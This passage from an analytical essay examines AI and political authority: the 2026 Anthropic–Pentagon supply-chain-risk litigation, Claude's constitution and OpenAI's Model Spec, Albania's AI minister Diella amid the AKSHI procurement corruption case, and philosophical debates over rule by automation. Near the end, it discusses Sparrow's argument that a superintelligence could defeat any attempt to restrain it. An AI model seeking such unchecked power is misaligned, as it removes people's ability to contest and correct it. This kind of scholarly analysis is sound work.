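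The ruling had limited practical effect because the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's action under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. The law requires only that someone might manipulate a product's design or operation and so stop it from working. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk.

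The majority found Anthropic's motives irrelevant. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but wrote that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a kill switch did not persuade them either, because Anthropic reshapes Claude in each new version and the Pentagon cannot make do with AI systems "trapped in amber". Katsas had raised this at the hearing in May, when he said that AI three months later would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

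The majority also relied on a disagreement about a real operation. Media reports in the record said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military contractor, about its own technology's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Katsas thought the episode had left officials unsure whether Claude would perform when they needed it.

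On free speech, the majority disagreed with Lin about the cause of the designation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept buying from it and negotiating with it, and officials acted only when it refused the clause. This shows that Anthropic's general opinions did not bother officials much, but it doesn't explain why Michael complained about the press in his memo. Perhaps Anthropic would have lost its contract for refusing in any case, and was blacklisted because of the public quarrel.

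Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so it covers only acts that are deliberately subversive and deceptive. She thought Congress had not meant the word to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's likely replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

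The majority was right that a maker's influence does not end when it hands over a model, because the customer will want the next one. The wording of the 2018 law also gives some support to Katsas's reading, since Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". But his reading is too broad, because every company that trains a language model affects what the model will refuse to do. Every supplier would therefore meet the definition, and the secretary could choose which ones to exclude. Anthropic differed from the others in what it would not sign, and it is odd to call a contract term manipulation of a product when Anthropic cannot enforce that term by technical means.

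On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

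### Who decides if Anthropic's limits go

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He was treating a maker's influence over a model as power over whoever uses it, and the majority applied the same idea in law when it treated motive as irrelevant. This reasoning resembles Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which even a kind master dominates. But Pettit is concerned with power that the other party cannot control, and the Pentagon had a good deal of control, since it could test each model, refuse an upgrade or buy from another supplier. People under a ruling AI would probably have none of these options, so if the Pentagon was right to worry about judgments hidden in a model, they would have much more reason to worry.

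How much power the two limits gave Anthropic depends on who would have applied them. A flat ban on two uses is narrow, and the customer knows about it in advance. But Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Lin describes this as an offer to relax the limits, and Anthropic may have meant it as a favour. Yet it would have given Anthropic's leaders more personal power than a flat ban, because they would have decided individual military cases by phone, the kind of discretion that people usually object to in officials.

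Hegseth also complained of "unelected tech executives", and he had a point, since Americans did not choose Amodei and cannot vote him out. Anthropic's lawyer answered in the appeals court that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. This is a good answer as long as there are other suppliers, which Hegseth himself said there were. It would be weaker if only one company could make a model good enough.

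The government had power over Anthropic as well. The company expected the full set of restrictions to cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred alarmed business customers contacted it. The D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation and described Anthropic's side of the case as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Other AI companies could infer from the dispute what refusing the government might cost them.

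Even without Anthropic's limits, Claude would not have been a neutral tool for the Pentagon. In practice, "all lawful uses" means the uses that the government's own lawyers consider lawful, at least until a court disagrees, and a secret surveillance programme may take a long time to reach a court. The D.C. Circuit describes how Claude could pick out a military target, determine that "engagement criteria are satisfied" and launch a strike. Officials would have to write those criteria, and the weapon would then carry out their choice each time it fired, without anyone deciding again.

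Neither side held the neutrality thesis. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that a model could carry its maker's moral judgments. On Anthropic's side, the *Amicus curiae brief in support of plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2026) argued that the First Amendment protects Claude's design, including its safeguards, much as it protects speech. Lin based her ruling on Anthropic's public statements, so she did not have to decide whether training a model is a way of speaking.

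The US government and Anthropic disagreed about which of them should set the limits, and the people whom autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would affect were not parties to the contract. Americans can at least elect a Congress that might restrict surveillance, but a foreigner whom Claude might identify as a target cannot vote in US elections and has no say in Anthropic's decisions.

### The published rules for Claude and ChatGPT

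Anthropic publishes many of the judgments it tries to build into Claude, though the government said it feared ones the company might hide. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, and Amodei has said this gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the D.C. Circuit that the training makes Claude follow principles such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. Political freedom is a contested ideal that many governments would not have chosen.

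The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say on safety. Anthropic's stated reason is that current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, and it does not claim any special wisdom. The constitution also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Makers rarely try to bind themselves this way, and the instruction might stop a rogue employee. It protects much less against the company as a whole, because Anthropic writes the constitution, can amend it, and trains the next model on it.

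OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of this. They must do this within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and subject to human oversight. OpenAI therefore defers more to users' wishes than Anthropic seems to, but it still sets the limits of that deference. Like Anthropic, it can rewrite its document without a vote by anyone outside the company.

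Publication makes this authority easier to see than the authority behind a low bridge, because readers can learn that the company claims the last word. But a published rule is only evidence of what the maker intends, since training may not produce the behavior it describes. Anthropic also wrote its constitution for the general versions of Claude and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so Americans cannot be sure that it contains the principles guiding the military's Claude. OpenAI's revision may have made its document harder to check, because it replaced much of the detailed guidance on style with broader values. Anyone can test whether a model follows a formatting rule, but people will disagree about whether an answer shows care.

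Publication does less to make this authority easier to contest. Critics can quote the documents and embarrass the companies, and customers can leave, but neither company has to answer objections or change anything in response. Senior Pentagon officials, by contrast, got Anthropic to give up most of its restrictions on military use through months of direct talks. Someone whose benefit application depended on Claude could read the same constitution as those officials, but Amodei would be unlikely to negotiate its terms with her.

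## Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a chatbot built on OpenAI's language models, would join his cabinet. Rama said it would oversee public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, and help make them "100% free of corruption". Three months later, prosecutors accused the heads of the agency that had built Diella of rigging tenders.

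### From chatbot to minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a text chatbot that directed people to the services they needed on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents and other public services. A later version had a voice and appeared as an animated woman in traditional dress. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built the chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's models run on Microsoft's cloud service, and AKSHI wrote the scripts that guide the answers. Diella's makers include an American company that trained the model, a state agency in Tirana that adapted it, and a prime minister who decided what it was for.

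The minister's face and voice came from an actor, Anila Bisha, who had agreed to their use on e-Albania until the end of 2025. In 2026 she sued the government, alleging that it had used them to create the minister without her permission. The government denies misusing her likeness.

Rama presented Diella as a minister on 11 September. The Express Tribune (2025), carrying a Reuters report, wrote that Diella would "manage and award all public tenders". According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), President Bajram Begaj approved a 16-member cabinet four days later that did not include Diella. Article 2 of his decree instead gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told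 DW that an AI minister has no constitutional basis because a minister must be accountable to citizens and an algorithm cannot be.

Legally, Diella is a project for which the prime minister is responsible. It helps that the decree names a responsible person, but it also puts the head of the government in charge of a system he had advertised as a way to clean up the government's own contracts.

On 18 September, when parliament met to debate the new government's programme, Rama had a speech by Diella's avatar shown on the chamber's screens. The speech included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional", which is doubtful given Article 100. Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes. Rama's Socialists then approved the programme while the opposition refused to vote. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that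 Diella was a political distraction and that the opposition, which disputed the legitimacy of the May election, had ended up "debating an avatar".

### What Diella has decided

Nobody seems to have reported a tender that Diella decided. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role, and Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, called it "just a chatbot". In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a policy paper for the European Movement Albania, Brojka (2026) reports an understanding that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for tenders. She says Rama's announcements border on public relations. AKSHI had not answered her questions when she published the paper in May.

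Little had changed by August, when IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that Diella would "eventually" help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. The government had not yet fully explained how. On 25 September Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), but there is still no public sign that Diella has awarded a contract.

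The full procurement system may be several years away. SamSearch's *Albania Unveils AI-Driven Procurement System to Enhance Public Transparency*, a summary of a government announcement, describes a platform called Diella that would cover everything from market research to contract monitoring, with full digitalisation before 2030. If Brojka is right about the separate system, the name may end up on software that has little in common with the chatbot.

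Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, which summarises a New York Times article from January 2026, seems to contradict all this. It says that experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations found that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. But it also says that Diella was only expected to start assessing bidders soon, so the claim about better decisions is probably a mistranslation of what the ministry was supposed to achieve.

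When Albania's parliament amended the procurement law in 2024, it permitted four uses of AI, according to Brojka: helping to draft tender documents, supporting electronic auctions and a related purchasing system, pausing and restarting tenders when somebody complains, and monitoring contracts. Choosing between rival bids is not clearly on this list, though supporting electronic auctions comes close. The amendments do not specify who would monitor the AI or which institution would be liable for its mistakes.

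The government has also planned 83 AI assistants for members of parliament and expected them to be working by the end of 2026. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* lists their tasks, including transcribing sessions and suggesting responses during debates. These assistants would advise politicians, but Diella's promised role is more consequential. Software in charge of procurement would probably help decide which companies win contracts, as AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* points out.

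### The investigation of AKSHI

On 16 December 2025 SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, announced measures against eight people. The authorities placed two of them, AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. SPAK suspects both of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). SPAK accuses two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of leading the group.

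Prosecutors allege that the group chose the winners in advance, inflated the value of tenders and used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints. They suspect that in 2025 someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he dropped appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. They also allege that officials took kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. They suspect that some of the money reached Agasi through invoices for work that nobody had done. Tirana Times reports that prosecutors believe the company that issued the invoices was set up for this purpose.

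Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that 19 procurement procedures were under investigation, with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. The ceiling is the most the contracts could have cost and does not measure how much money, if any, was stolen. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

A special court approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeal court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested. French police arrested Beqiraj in July 2026 after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power station. Albanian police arrested Agasi on 26 August.

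As of that August, prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two technology company owners, but had indicted none of them. The investigation was still growing in November. Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026) reports that investigators had traced two €250,000 transfers from companies linked to Agasi to a German business allegedly connected to a brother of Vlora Hyseni, the former head of the state intelligence service. They suspect the money was a bribe for information and support.

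Karçanaj, who no longer runs AKSHI, is out of house arrest. After her lawyers appealed, the High Court replaced it with a ban on leaving the country and a requirement to report to the judicial police twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026) reports that she was still checking in with the police on 17 November. No trial or conviction has been reported, so the account of how the scheme worked remains an allegation by prosecutors.

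### A minister with no cousins

Rama's main argument for Diella, as quoted by DESIblitz, was that it "has no personal interests, she has no cousins". He has called Albania "a country of cousins", where it is hard to be completely fair. His concern is well founded, since Transparency International ranks Albania 91st of 182 countries for perceived corruption, and an official who scores bids may well have a relative at one of the companies. The philosophical case for replacing officials' discretion with automated rules starts from a similar worry.

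The argument is sound, but only for favouritism in the scoring of bids. A program has no family to enrich, and if it scored every bid by the same published criteria, a minister's cousin would have no advantage. Prosecutors in the AKSHI case allege misconduct that mostly happened before and after scoring.

Suppose three companies bid to maintain some government servers. Two of them secretly belong to one group and bid €5 million and €5.2 million. The third, an independent company, bids €3 million, but its owner withdraws after a threat. An impartial program would then compare the two remaining bids and correctly choose the one for €5 million. The public would pay €2 million more than the independent company had offered, and the record of the decision would show no mistake.

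The automated complaint handling that the 2024 law permits has the same weakness. If a businessman drops his complaint because somebody has threatened him, software that restarts a tender once a complaint is resolved would still restart the tender. The software might even help the group, since a human official could have wondered why the businessman suddenly changed his mind.

The people who run the system can also favour a company without changing its scores. They may require experience that only one bidder has, or give so much weight to past contracts with the state that newcomers cannot win. This would be an embedded choice, and the program would repeat it in every tender that used the criteria. U4's *Government by AI* (2025), a commentary from an anti-corruption research centre, makes the general point that people supply such a system's "rules, data, and purpose".

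Training data may cause problems even if everyone now at AKSHI is honest. A model trained on past tenders might learn that certain companies usually win and treat this as a sign of quality. If those companies won by bribery, Brojka warns, the AI would favour them again and make the result look legitimate. U4 adds that systems trained to detect corruption only from prosecuted cases may miss the kinds that nobody caught, and may learn to flag the wrong people if some of those prosecutions were politically motivated.

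A lack of interests also has a drawback that Rama did not mention. Besides any interest in favoring relatives, officials have an interest in staying out of prison, which sometimes leads them to refuse an order or report it. A former deputy director of AKSHI reportedly became an important witness for the prosecution. A program's logs may be better evidence than a person's memory, but only if someone chooses to read them. If someone writes the criteria to suit one company, this may not be evident from the list, and the program would then have no grounds for refusing to apply them.

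The case is relevant because AKSHI buys the state's computer systems, runs them and built Diella, the proposed remedy for corrupt purchasing. Its leaders would have had the access to tamper with an automated tender even if a court clears them, and they would also have had the motive if they did what prosecutors allege. None of this shows that anyone at AKSHI tampered with Diella.

### Prosecutors as a check on the makers

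The scandal can also count in the Albanian state's favour. Alfapress' translation of the *New York Times* article that Koha summarises mentions the worry that Diella's makers could program it to ignore evidence of corruption. Dr Hoxhaj, whom the newspaper interviewed, replied that "only time will tell" but noted that the government had not interfered in the investigation. He thought it mattered that the suspects "were exposed, and not hidden".

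This is good evidence against the view that Albanian institutions are too weak to control a powerful machine. According to figures Brojka cites, 30 former high officials have been prosecuted in corruption cases and 10 convicted. On the day of the AKSHI operation, SPAK also sought the arrest of Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister. SPAK's independence has limits, since it first had to ask parliament, where Rama's party has a majority, to lift her immunity. But prosecutors who worked for Rama would probably not have made that request.

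The reply is weaker as a defence of Diella. Investigators built the AKSHI case from phones, bank transfers and witnesses, and they had to judge whom to believe. An AI minister was supposed to reduce the need for this kind of human discretion. The investigators also acted after the agency had awarded many of the contracts.

Prosecutors can pursue only crimes. Paying an engineer to raise one company's score is a crime, but weighting experience at 40 percent of the score and price at 30 usually is not, even if this shuts out every small company in the country. A designer could choose those weights in good faith. Only the losing bidders would be likely to object, and they would need to know the weights.

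### What an audit would have to cover

The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable. An audit that only checked whether the program had applied its criteria correctly would have found nothing wrong with the €5 million contract. It would have to cover the whole process:

| Stage | How someone could favour a company | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tender | Requirements that only one bidder meets | Every draft, with the names of those who changed it |
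| Preparing the system | Training on tenders that somebody had rigged | The data, and the rules for labelling good and bad bids |
| Running the system | A changed instruction or a different model | A dated record of each version, prompt and login |
| Bids and complaints | Sham competitors or threats | Records of who owns the bidders, and interviews with those who withdrew |
| After the award | Inflated invoices, or officials overruling the result | Payments, finished work and reasons for each override |

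Some of these checks are easy. An auditor could submit the same bid under ten company names and see whether the score changed. This would catch a crude preference for one company but could miss a bias that appeared only when a bid contained a certain phrase, like the trigger in Betley and colleagues' experiment. So the auditor would need the record of changes as well as the test results.

Brojka recommends filtering tenders flagged for corruption out of the training data, but no court has yet ruled on AKSHI's 19 tenders. Leaving them in might teach the system to copy a fraud. If the staff removed every tender that anyone had called corrupt, however, a company could influence the system by accusing its rivals. Somebody would have to decide which suspicions to act on, and the audit should cover that decision too.

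Who does the auditing also matters. AKSHI would probably hold the logs, and an auditor who could see only what AKSHI chose to hand over would depend on the agency under examination. The agency has run some tenders as state secrets, so outsiders would need clearance to examine those. AKSHI presumably does not have OpenAI's training data, so it could not hand that over. Brojka wants the staff who use the system to have the skills to spot its errors, and U4 suggests that foreign donors should pay independent groups and journalists to scrutinise it.

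Companies can use what openness reveals about the system to game it. U4 imagines bidders asking a tender chatbot what earlier losers did right, then tailoring their applications to the answers. Publishing the criteria to everyone at once would at least prevent well-connected companies from being the only ones to know them.

A human official could also sign off each award. DW says the European Union's AI Act, which does not yet bind Albania, treats such systems as high-risk and requires this. Brojka is more cautious, writing that procurement software may fall outside the high-risk category if it only performs a narrow task or prepares work for a person to review. Either way, an official with the power to reject the result might favour relatives, and sign-off would add little protection if the official always accepted it. U4 calls the tendency to rely on automated decisions automation bias,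 and warns that it can hide corruption behind "the computer says no".

Some people across the Western Balkans worry that politicians will use AI ministers as scapegoats. Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* quotes one observer's joke, "When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot." The decree that made Rama responsible for Diella should make this harder. But besides a politician to blame, a company that lost a tender would need to see why it lost. It would also need to be able to complain, without fear of reprisals against its owner, to somebody who could reverse the award without asking AKSHI.

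## The argument that machine rule leaves no one superior

Edi Rama recommended Albania's AI minister partly because it has no cousins to favor. Sparks and Jayaram object more generally that even an impartial, well-meaning official has power over other people simply by being free to decide their cases either way. They propose rule by automation, which replaces officials' discretion in administering, enforcing or adjudicating the law with an automated process. The process does not have to involve AI, since a red-light camera that issues its own fines would count. People would still make the laws.

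They defend the proposal with one argument about freedom and another about equality. Both depend on the idea that a machine cannot be anyone's superior in the way a person can.

### The argument from freedom

The first argument uses Philip Pettit's account of domination and has four steps:

1. An agent dominates people by having the power to interfere intentionally in their choices when nobody controls how the agent uses it.
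2. Officials with discretion have this kind of power, even under good laws.
3. An automated system has no will, so it cannot have this kind of power.
4. Replacing officials' discretion with automated systems therefore makes people freer.

Each part of the definition in the first step excludes some cases. A capitalist economy may put people under great pressure, but it is not an agent, so it does not dominate them. Storms and bad luck interfere with people's plans, but not intentionally. An official who can do only what the law requires has no uncontrolled power.

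The second step starts from the old observation that laws cannot apply themselves. An official has to decide which law fits a case, what it means and sometimes how severe the penalty should be. Where the law leaves these questions open, the citizen again depends on the official's will.

Pettit himself rejects this step. By Sparks and Jayaram's account, he thinks discretion is harmless under four conditions: people can contest the decision and have abuses punished, the official is trustworthy by local standards, citizens have equal influence over the laws that constrain the official, and those laws rest on reasons that everyone can accept. On his view, someone who loses under these conditions has just had tough luck. Sparks and Jayaram reply with the example of a society that meets all four conditions and lets the police search anyone they reasonably suspect. Because "reasonable suspicion"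 is vague, the authorities will often defer to the officer, so someone searched without consent is still subject to the officer's will, even if the officer is benevolent.

Pettit's recent statement of the tough-luck test seems to support the argument that machine rule leaves no one superior. A decision passes the test if the system, working properly, would have produced it even without any hostility from officials. The test makes sense when the government builds a prison near someone's home, because we can ask whether a fair planning process would have chosen the same site. But when an officer searches a man under a vague rule, there may be no answer, because one reasonable officer would have searched him and another would have let him walk on.

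Pettit could also say that somebody has to apply the law, and that without law citizens would be free to dominate one another, which would be worse. Sparks and Jayaram answer that discretion is no longer inevitable, because machines can apply rules too. Other philosophers defend discretion because it lets experts fit abstract laws to particular cases. That is a reason to expect better decisions, but it doesn't show that people are freer under them.

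Automating a standard such as reasonable suspicion is harder than this suggests, because a program cannot leave the standard vague. Somebody has to choose which signs count as suspicious and how many are enough, as Amsterdam's team did when it flagged every welfare application with a score above 0.56. The designer who makes these choices exercises some of the discretion that the officer loses.

For the third step, Sparks and Jayaram describe three improvements. People are no longer subject to an official's will. Decisions stop varying from one official to the next, so if the system is transparent enough, people can predict them and plan their lives. People also have no reason to flatter a machine, because its decisions don't depend on mood.

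Pettit defines agents so broadly that machines may count. His definition covers agents that make a new plan for each situation, but also those that only follow ready-made plans, like a team of lifeguards with one procedure for a swimmer caught in a current and another for a swimmer with cramp. A camera that detects a car crossing on red and fines the driver might just qualify as an agent of the second kind.

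Even so, the camera would probably not dominate anyone. Pettit argues that a group limited to ready-made plans cannot interfere with people at will if none of its plans allows it. Drivers who follow the rules of the road can together avoid collisions, for example, but they have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. Similarly, the camera can fine people who cross on red but cannot choose to target a particular driver. The third step therefore holds for simple systems, though this is because they cannot interfere at will, whether or not they are agents. This reasoning would not apply to a system that made its own plans.

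### The argument from equality

The second argument draws on Paul Gowder's account of how the rule of law prevents hierarchy, which has three requirements:

| | What it requires | Whom it keeps equal |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Officials use force only under existing and reasonably specific rules, which they interpret reasonably and in good faith | Citizens and officials |
| Publicity | The state publishes its rules, explains how they apply, and lets people argue about their own cases | Citizens and officials |
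| Generality | Neither the rules nor officials' interpretations of them distinguish between people for irrelevant reasons | Citizens and one another |

Sparks and Jayaram argue that automation helps with regularity, because a machine may misinterpret a rule but never in bad faith. They say it also helps with generality, because designers can limit a program to acceptable factors more reliably than anyone can limit what a judge considers. They do not make a similar argument for publicity, and COMPAS shows why one would be difficult to make. Eric Loomis could check the answers in his file, but nobody would tell him how the formula weighed them.

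The rules themselves can also lack generality, and automating their application does not correct this. Kolodny imagines a society that announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaulting white people than for assaulting Black people, although both punishments deter equally well. White people are no safer as a result, but the law shows them more regard. If a sentencing program applied this law without error, Black people would still have just as much reason to object.

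The argument also concerns influence over the law. Kolodny holds that a procedure can treat people as equals by giving everyone the same influence, even if that is none. For example, a lottery is a good way to choose who must serve in the army, although a vote may be a better way to choose a president. When a procedure does give people influence, a particular group may capture it and place itself above the rest.

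Kolodny therefore sees an advantage in inherited laws. Their authors are dead, so the living have no ongoing relationship with them in which anyone could be an inferior. The dead cannot enforce their laws, but Sparks and Jayaram suggest that a machine could enforce them, since a machine cannot be anyone's social superior either.

The comparison with the dead is weaker than it looks. A law from 1890 is still in force because living legislators have not repealed it. Pettit counts citizens as upholding a constitutional rule if they could remove it and do not, and the same seems true of ordinary statutes. Living people therefore have power over inherited laws, some more than others. A machine's makers are usually also alive and able to change it, but it would take a longer argument to settle whether this puts them above everyone else.

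### Whose will the machine carries out

An obvious objection is that an automated system is only a tool that carries out the will of the people who design or install it. If an official with wide discretion commissions a program built around the official's priorities, its decisions are really the official's. Sparks and Jayaram point out that people have long made the same complaint about laws, which can be instruments of whoever writes them.

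Their first reply is that general rules set in advance are still better than decisions made case by case. They quote Frank Lovett, a political theorist who works on domination, on what happens when a powerful group starts to govern a weaker one by public rules. Members of the weaker group now know what to expect, can plan their lives, and do not have to curry favour with anyone as long as they follow the rules.

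This is a real gain, but it lasts only while the rules stay the same. If a government could rewrite its automated courts' instructions as quickly as xAI rewrote Grok's, their decisions would become unpredictable again. Even on this reply, the weaker group remains weaker. Müller (2023) objects in *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule* that automation limits how people may use power over others but leaves that power with those who deploy the system.

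Sparks and Jayaram expect that many republicans, as philosophers who share Pettit's view of freedom call themselves, would not be satisfied with this reply either. So they add a second one. An automated system does not transmit its makers' will if

- representatives whom citizens elect with equal votes adopt it, or delegate the job to someone else,
- citizens can contest its decisions, and
- it gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept.

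Their example of a system that fails is a bank's algorithm for deciding who gets a loan, which meets none of the three conditions. The algorithm may be perfectly consistent, but the applicants are still subject to the bankers' will.

Pettit adds the third condition because he does not think elections are enough. Representatives promise different things to different voters and then bargain with one another, so they have a good deal of discretion over the outcome. If they may use only reasons that all citizens can accept, the result will at least be acceptable to everyone, even if few consider it ideal. Citizens do not have to debate each decision, because election campaigns and court hearings are supposed to reveal which reasons are acceptable.

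The second reply is much stronger than the first, but little of its strength comes from automation. The elections, the appeals and the limits on reasons stop the system from imposing its makers' will, and they would also stop a paper checklist from doing so. Automating the checklist also prevents clerks from quietly ignoring it.

The conditions are also hard to meet. In Amsterdam, the designers and the welfare recipients at first disagreed even about whether to use an applicant's age. Nobody sets the weight of each factor in a language model, so a promise to use only acceptable factors would be hard to keep.

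Contestability causes a further problem, because letting citizens appeal to a human official brings back the official's discretion. Sparks and Jayaram accept this, but they note that the first decision has consequences even if someone later reverses it, so it is still worth automating. They also suggest a second automated system could handle the appeals. This might work for a driver whose number plate the camera misread, but a driver who thinks the fine is too high for everyone would need to reach a person who can change the rule.

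### Domination without a dominator

Theorists disagree about the first step of the argument from freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018), much of the current debate is about three questions, one of which is who or what can dominate.

The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke thinks that domination requires a power that social norms support, not just a lucky opportunity. In her view, looking for a powerful agent misses this support, which is the most important part. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), she imagines a mugger pointing a gun at someone in a park. Pettit would say that the mugger dominates his victim, but Gädeke thinks this depends on the society around the park. If people tolerate attacks on women, the mugger dominates every woman he has noticed, because he could rob any of them and get away with it. He does not dominate the men, although he could shoot them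 too, because the authorities would punish him.

A woman the mugger has not noticed is not in his power, but she still lives under norms that make her vulnerable and that she cannot change. Even if she avoids men altogether, she has less standing than they do. Gädeke calls this systemic domination.

Sparks and Jayaram take Gädeke to mean that domination can exist without agents. If so, they say, republicans have no special reason to favour automation, and the case for it has to rest on equality. They may be conceding more than they need to, because Gädeke says that systemic domination is "not agent-less" and that the system has no power beyond the people acting in it. The system persists because countless people go along with its norms every day, even though none of them individually dominates the woman.

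Whether automation would help a woman in Gädeke's sexist society depends on where the prejudice is. Rape may be illegal there, but cases hardly ever reach a court. An automated process that applied the written law to every complaint might help women a great deal. It would not help if the law itself favoured men, or if the system learned from the records of prejudiced officials, which was also a danger with Amsterdam's Smart Check.

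Kolodny replies that Gädeke is describing social hierarchy rather than domination. In her example, a cab driver passes a Black person to pick up a white person standing further back in the line. The driver is not interfering with anyone's choices, yet white people in that society can get more from others than Black people can. Kolodny finds it odd to say that white people dominate people whom they may have no power to affect. For machine rule, this dispute mainly affects what we call the problem. Both philosophers would agree that a person can have a lower standing than others even if no human official ever decides her case.

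### A machine with a will of its own

Sparks and Jayaram's argument from freedom covers only machines without a will. In a footnote about blame, they acknowledge that a highly advanced AI might have something equivalent to a will, but they set this possibility aside as remote from their concerns. That was easier to do in 2022 than it is now, when AI systems plan their own way through long tasks. Such systems roughly fit Pettit's description of an agent that makes its own plans, though whether they have wills remains an open question.

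Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, considers a superintelligence far more capable than people at almost everything. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, such machines might keep us as pets. Many researchers have since asked how to make a superintelligence friendly. Sparrow replies that even under a friendly one we would still be like pets, because we would have only the freedom it allowed us, just as a dog can roam the house only because its owner lets it.

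Sparrow argues that a friendly AI's power would be arbitrary even if it interfered only for our own good, as a benevolent dictator's is. Power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can challenge it, and can stop it if they get no good answer. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but a superintelligence, as theorists usually describe it, could defeat any attempt to restrain it. It might ask people what they wanted and carry out their wishes, but it could stop doing so whenever it chose.

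A harder case is an AI that will never want to harm anyone. Sparrow thinks that even this is not enough to prevent domination, because the AI could still harm people if it wanted to. Its design would have to make it incapable of wanting to harm them. He doubts whether such a machine would be an agent. If it is not, it does not dominate anyone, and Sparks and Jayaram's case for automation may apply to it after all. But its fixed goals would have to be right from the start. Sparrow warns that the machine's idea of our interests might come to differ from our own, and he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence.

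Kolodny counts only natural persons as superiors, so on his view even a superintelligence that ruled the world would be nobody's superior. Gädeke sets such a being aside too, because she is concerned with power that people sustain among themselves. But Sparrow expects that people would try to please the AI much as dogs and cats please their owners. Pettit's eyeball test is meant to detect this fear and deference, so domination seems to describe the wrong better than inferiority does.

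### AI decisions at the border

Sparrow's objection depends on a superintelligence, but another arises even with ordinary software. In *Dehumanising Borders*, Branford (2026) asks whether AI could make border controls more respectful of people's equality.

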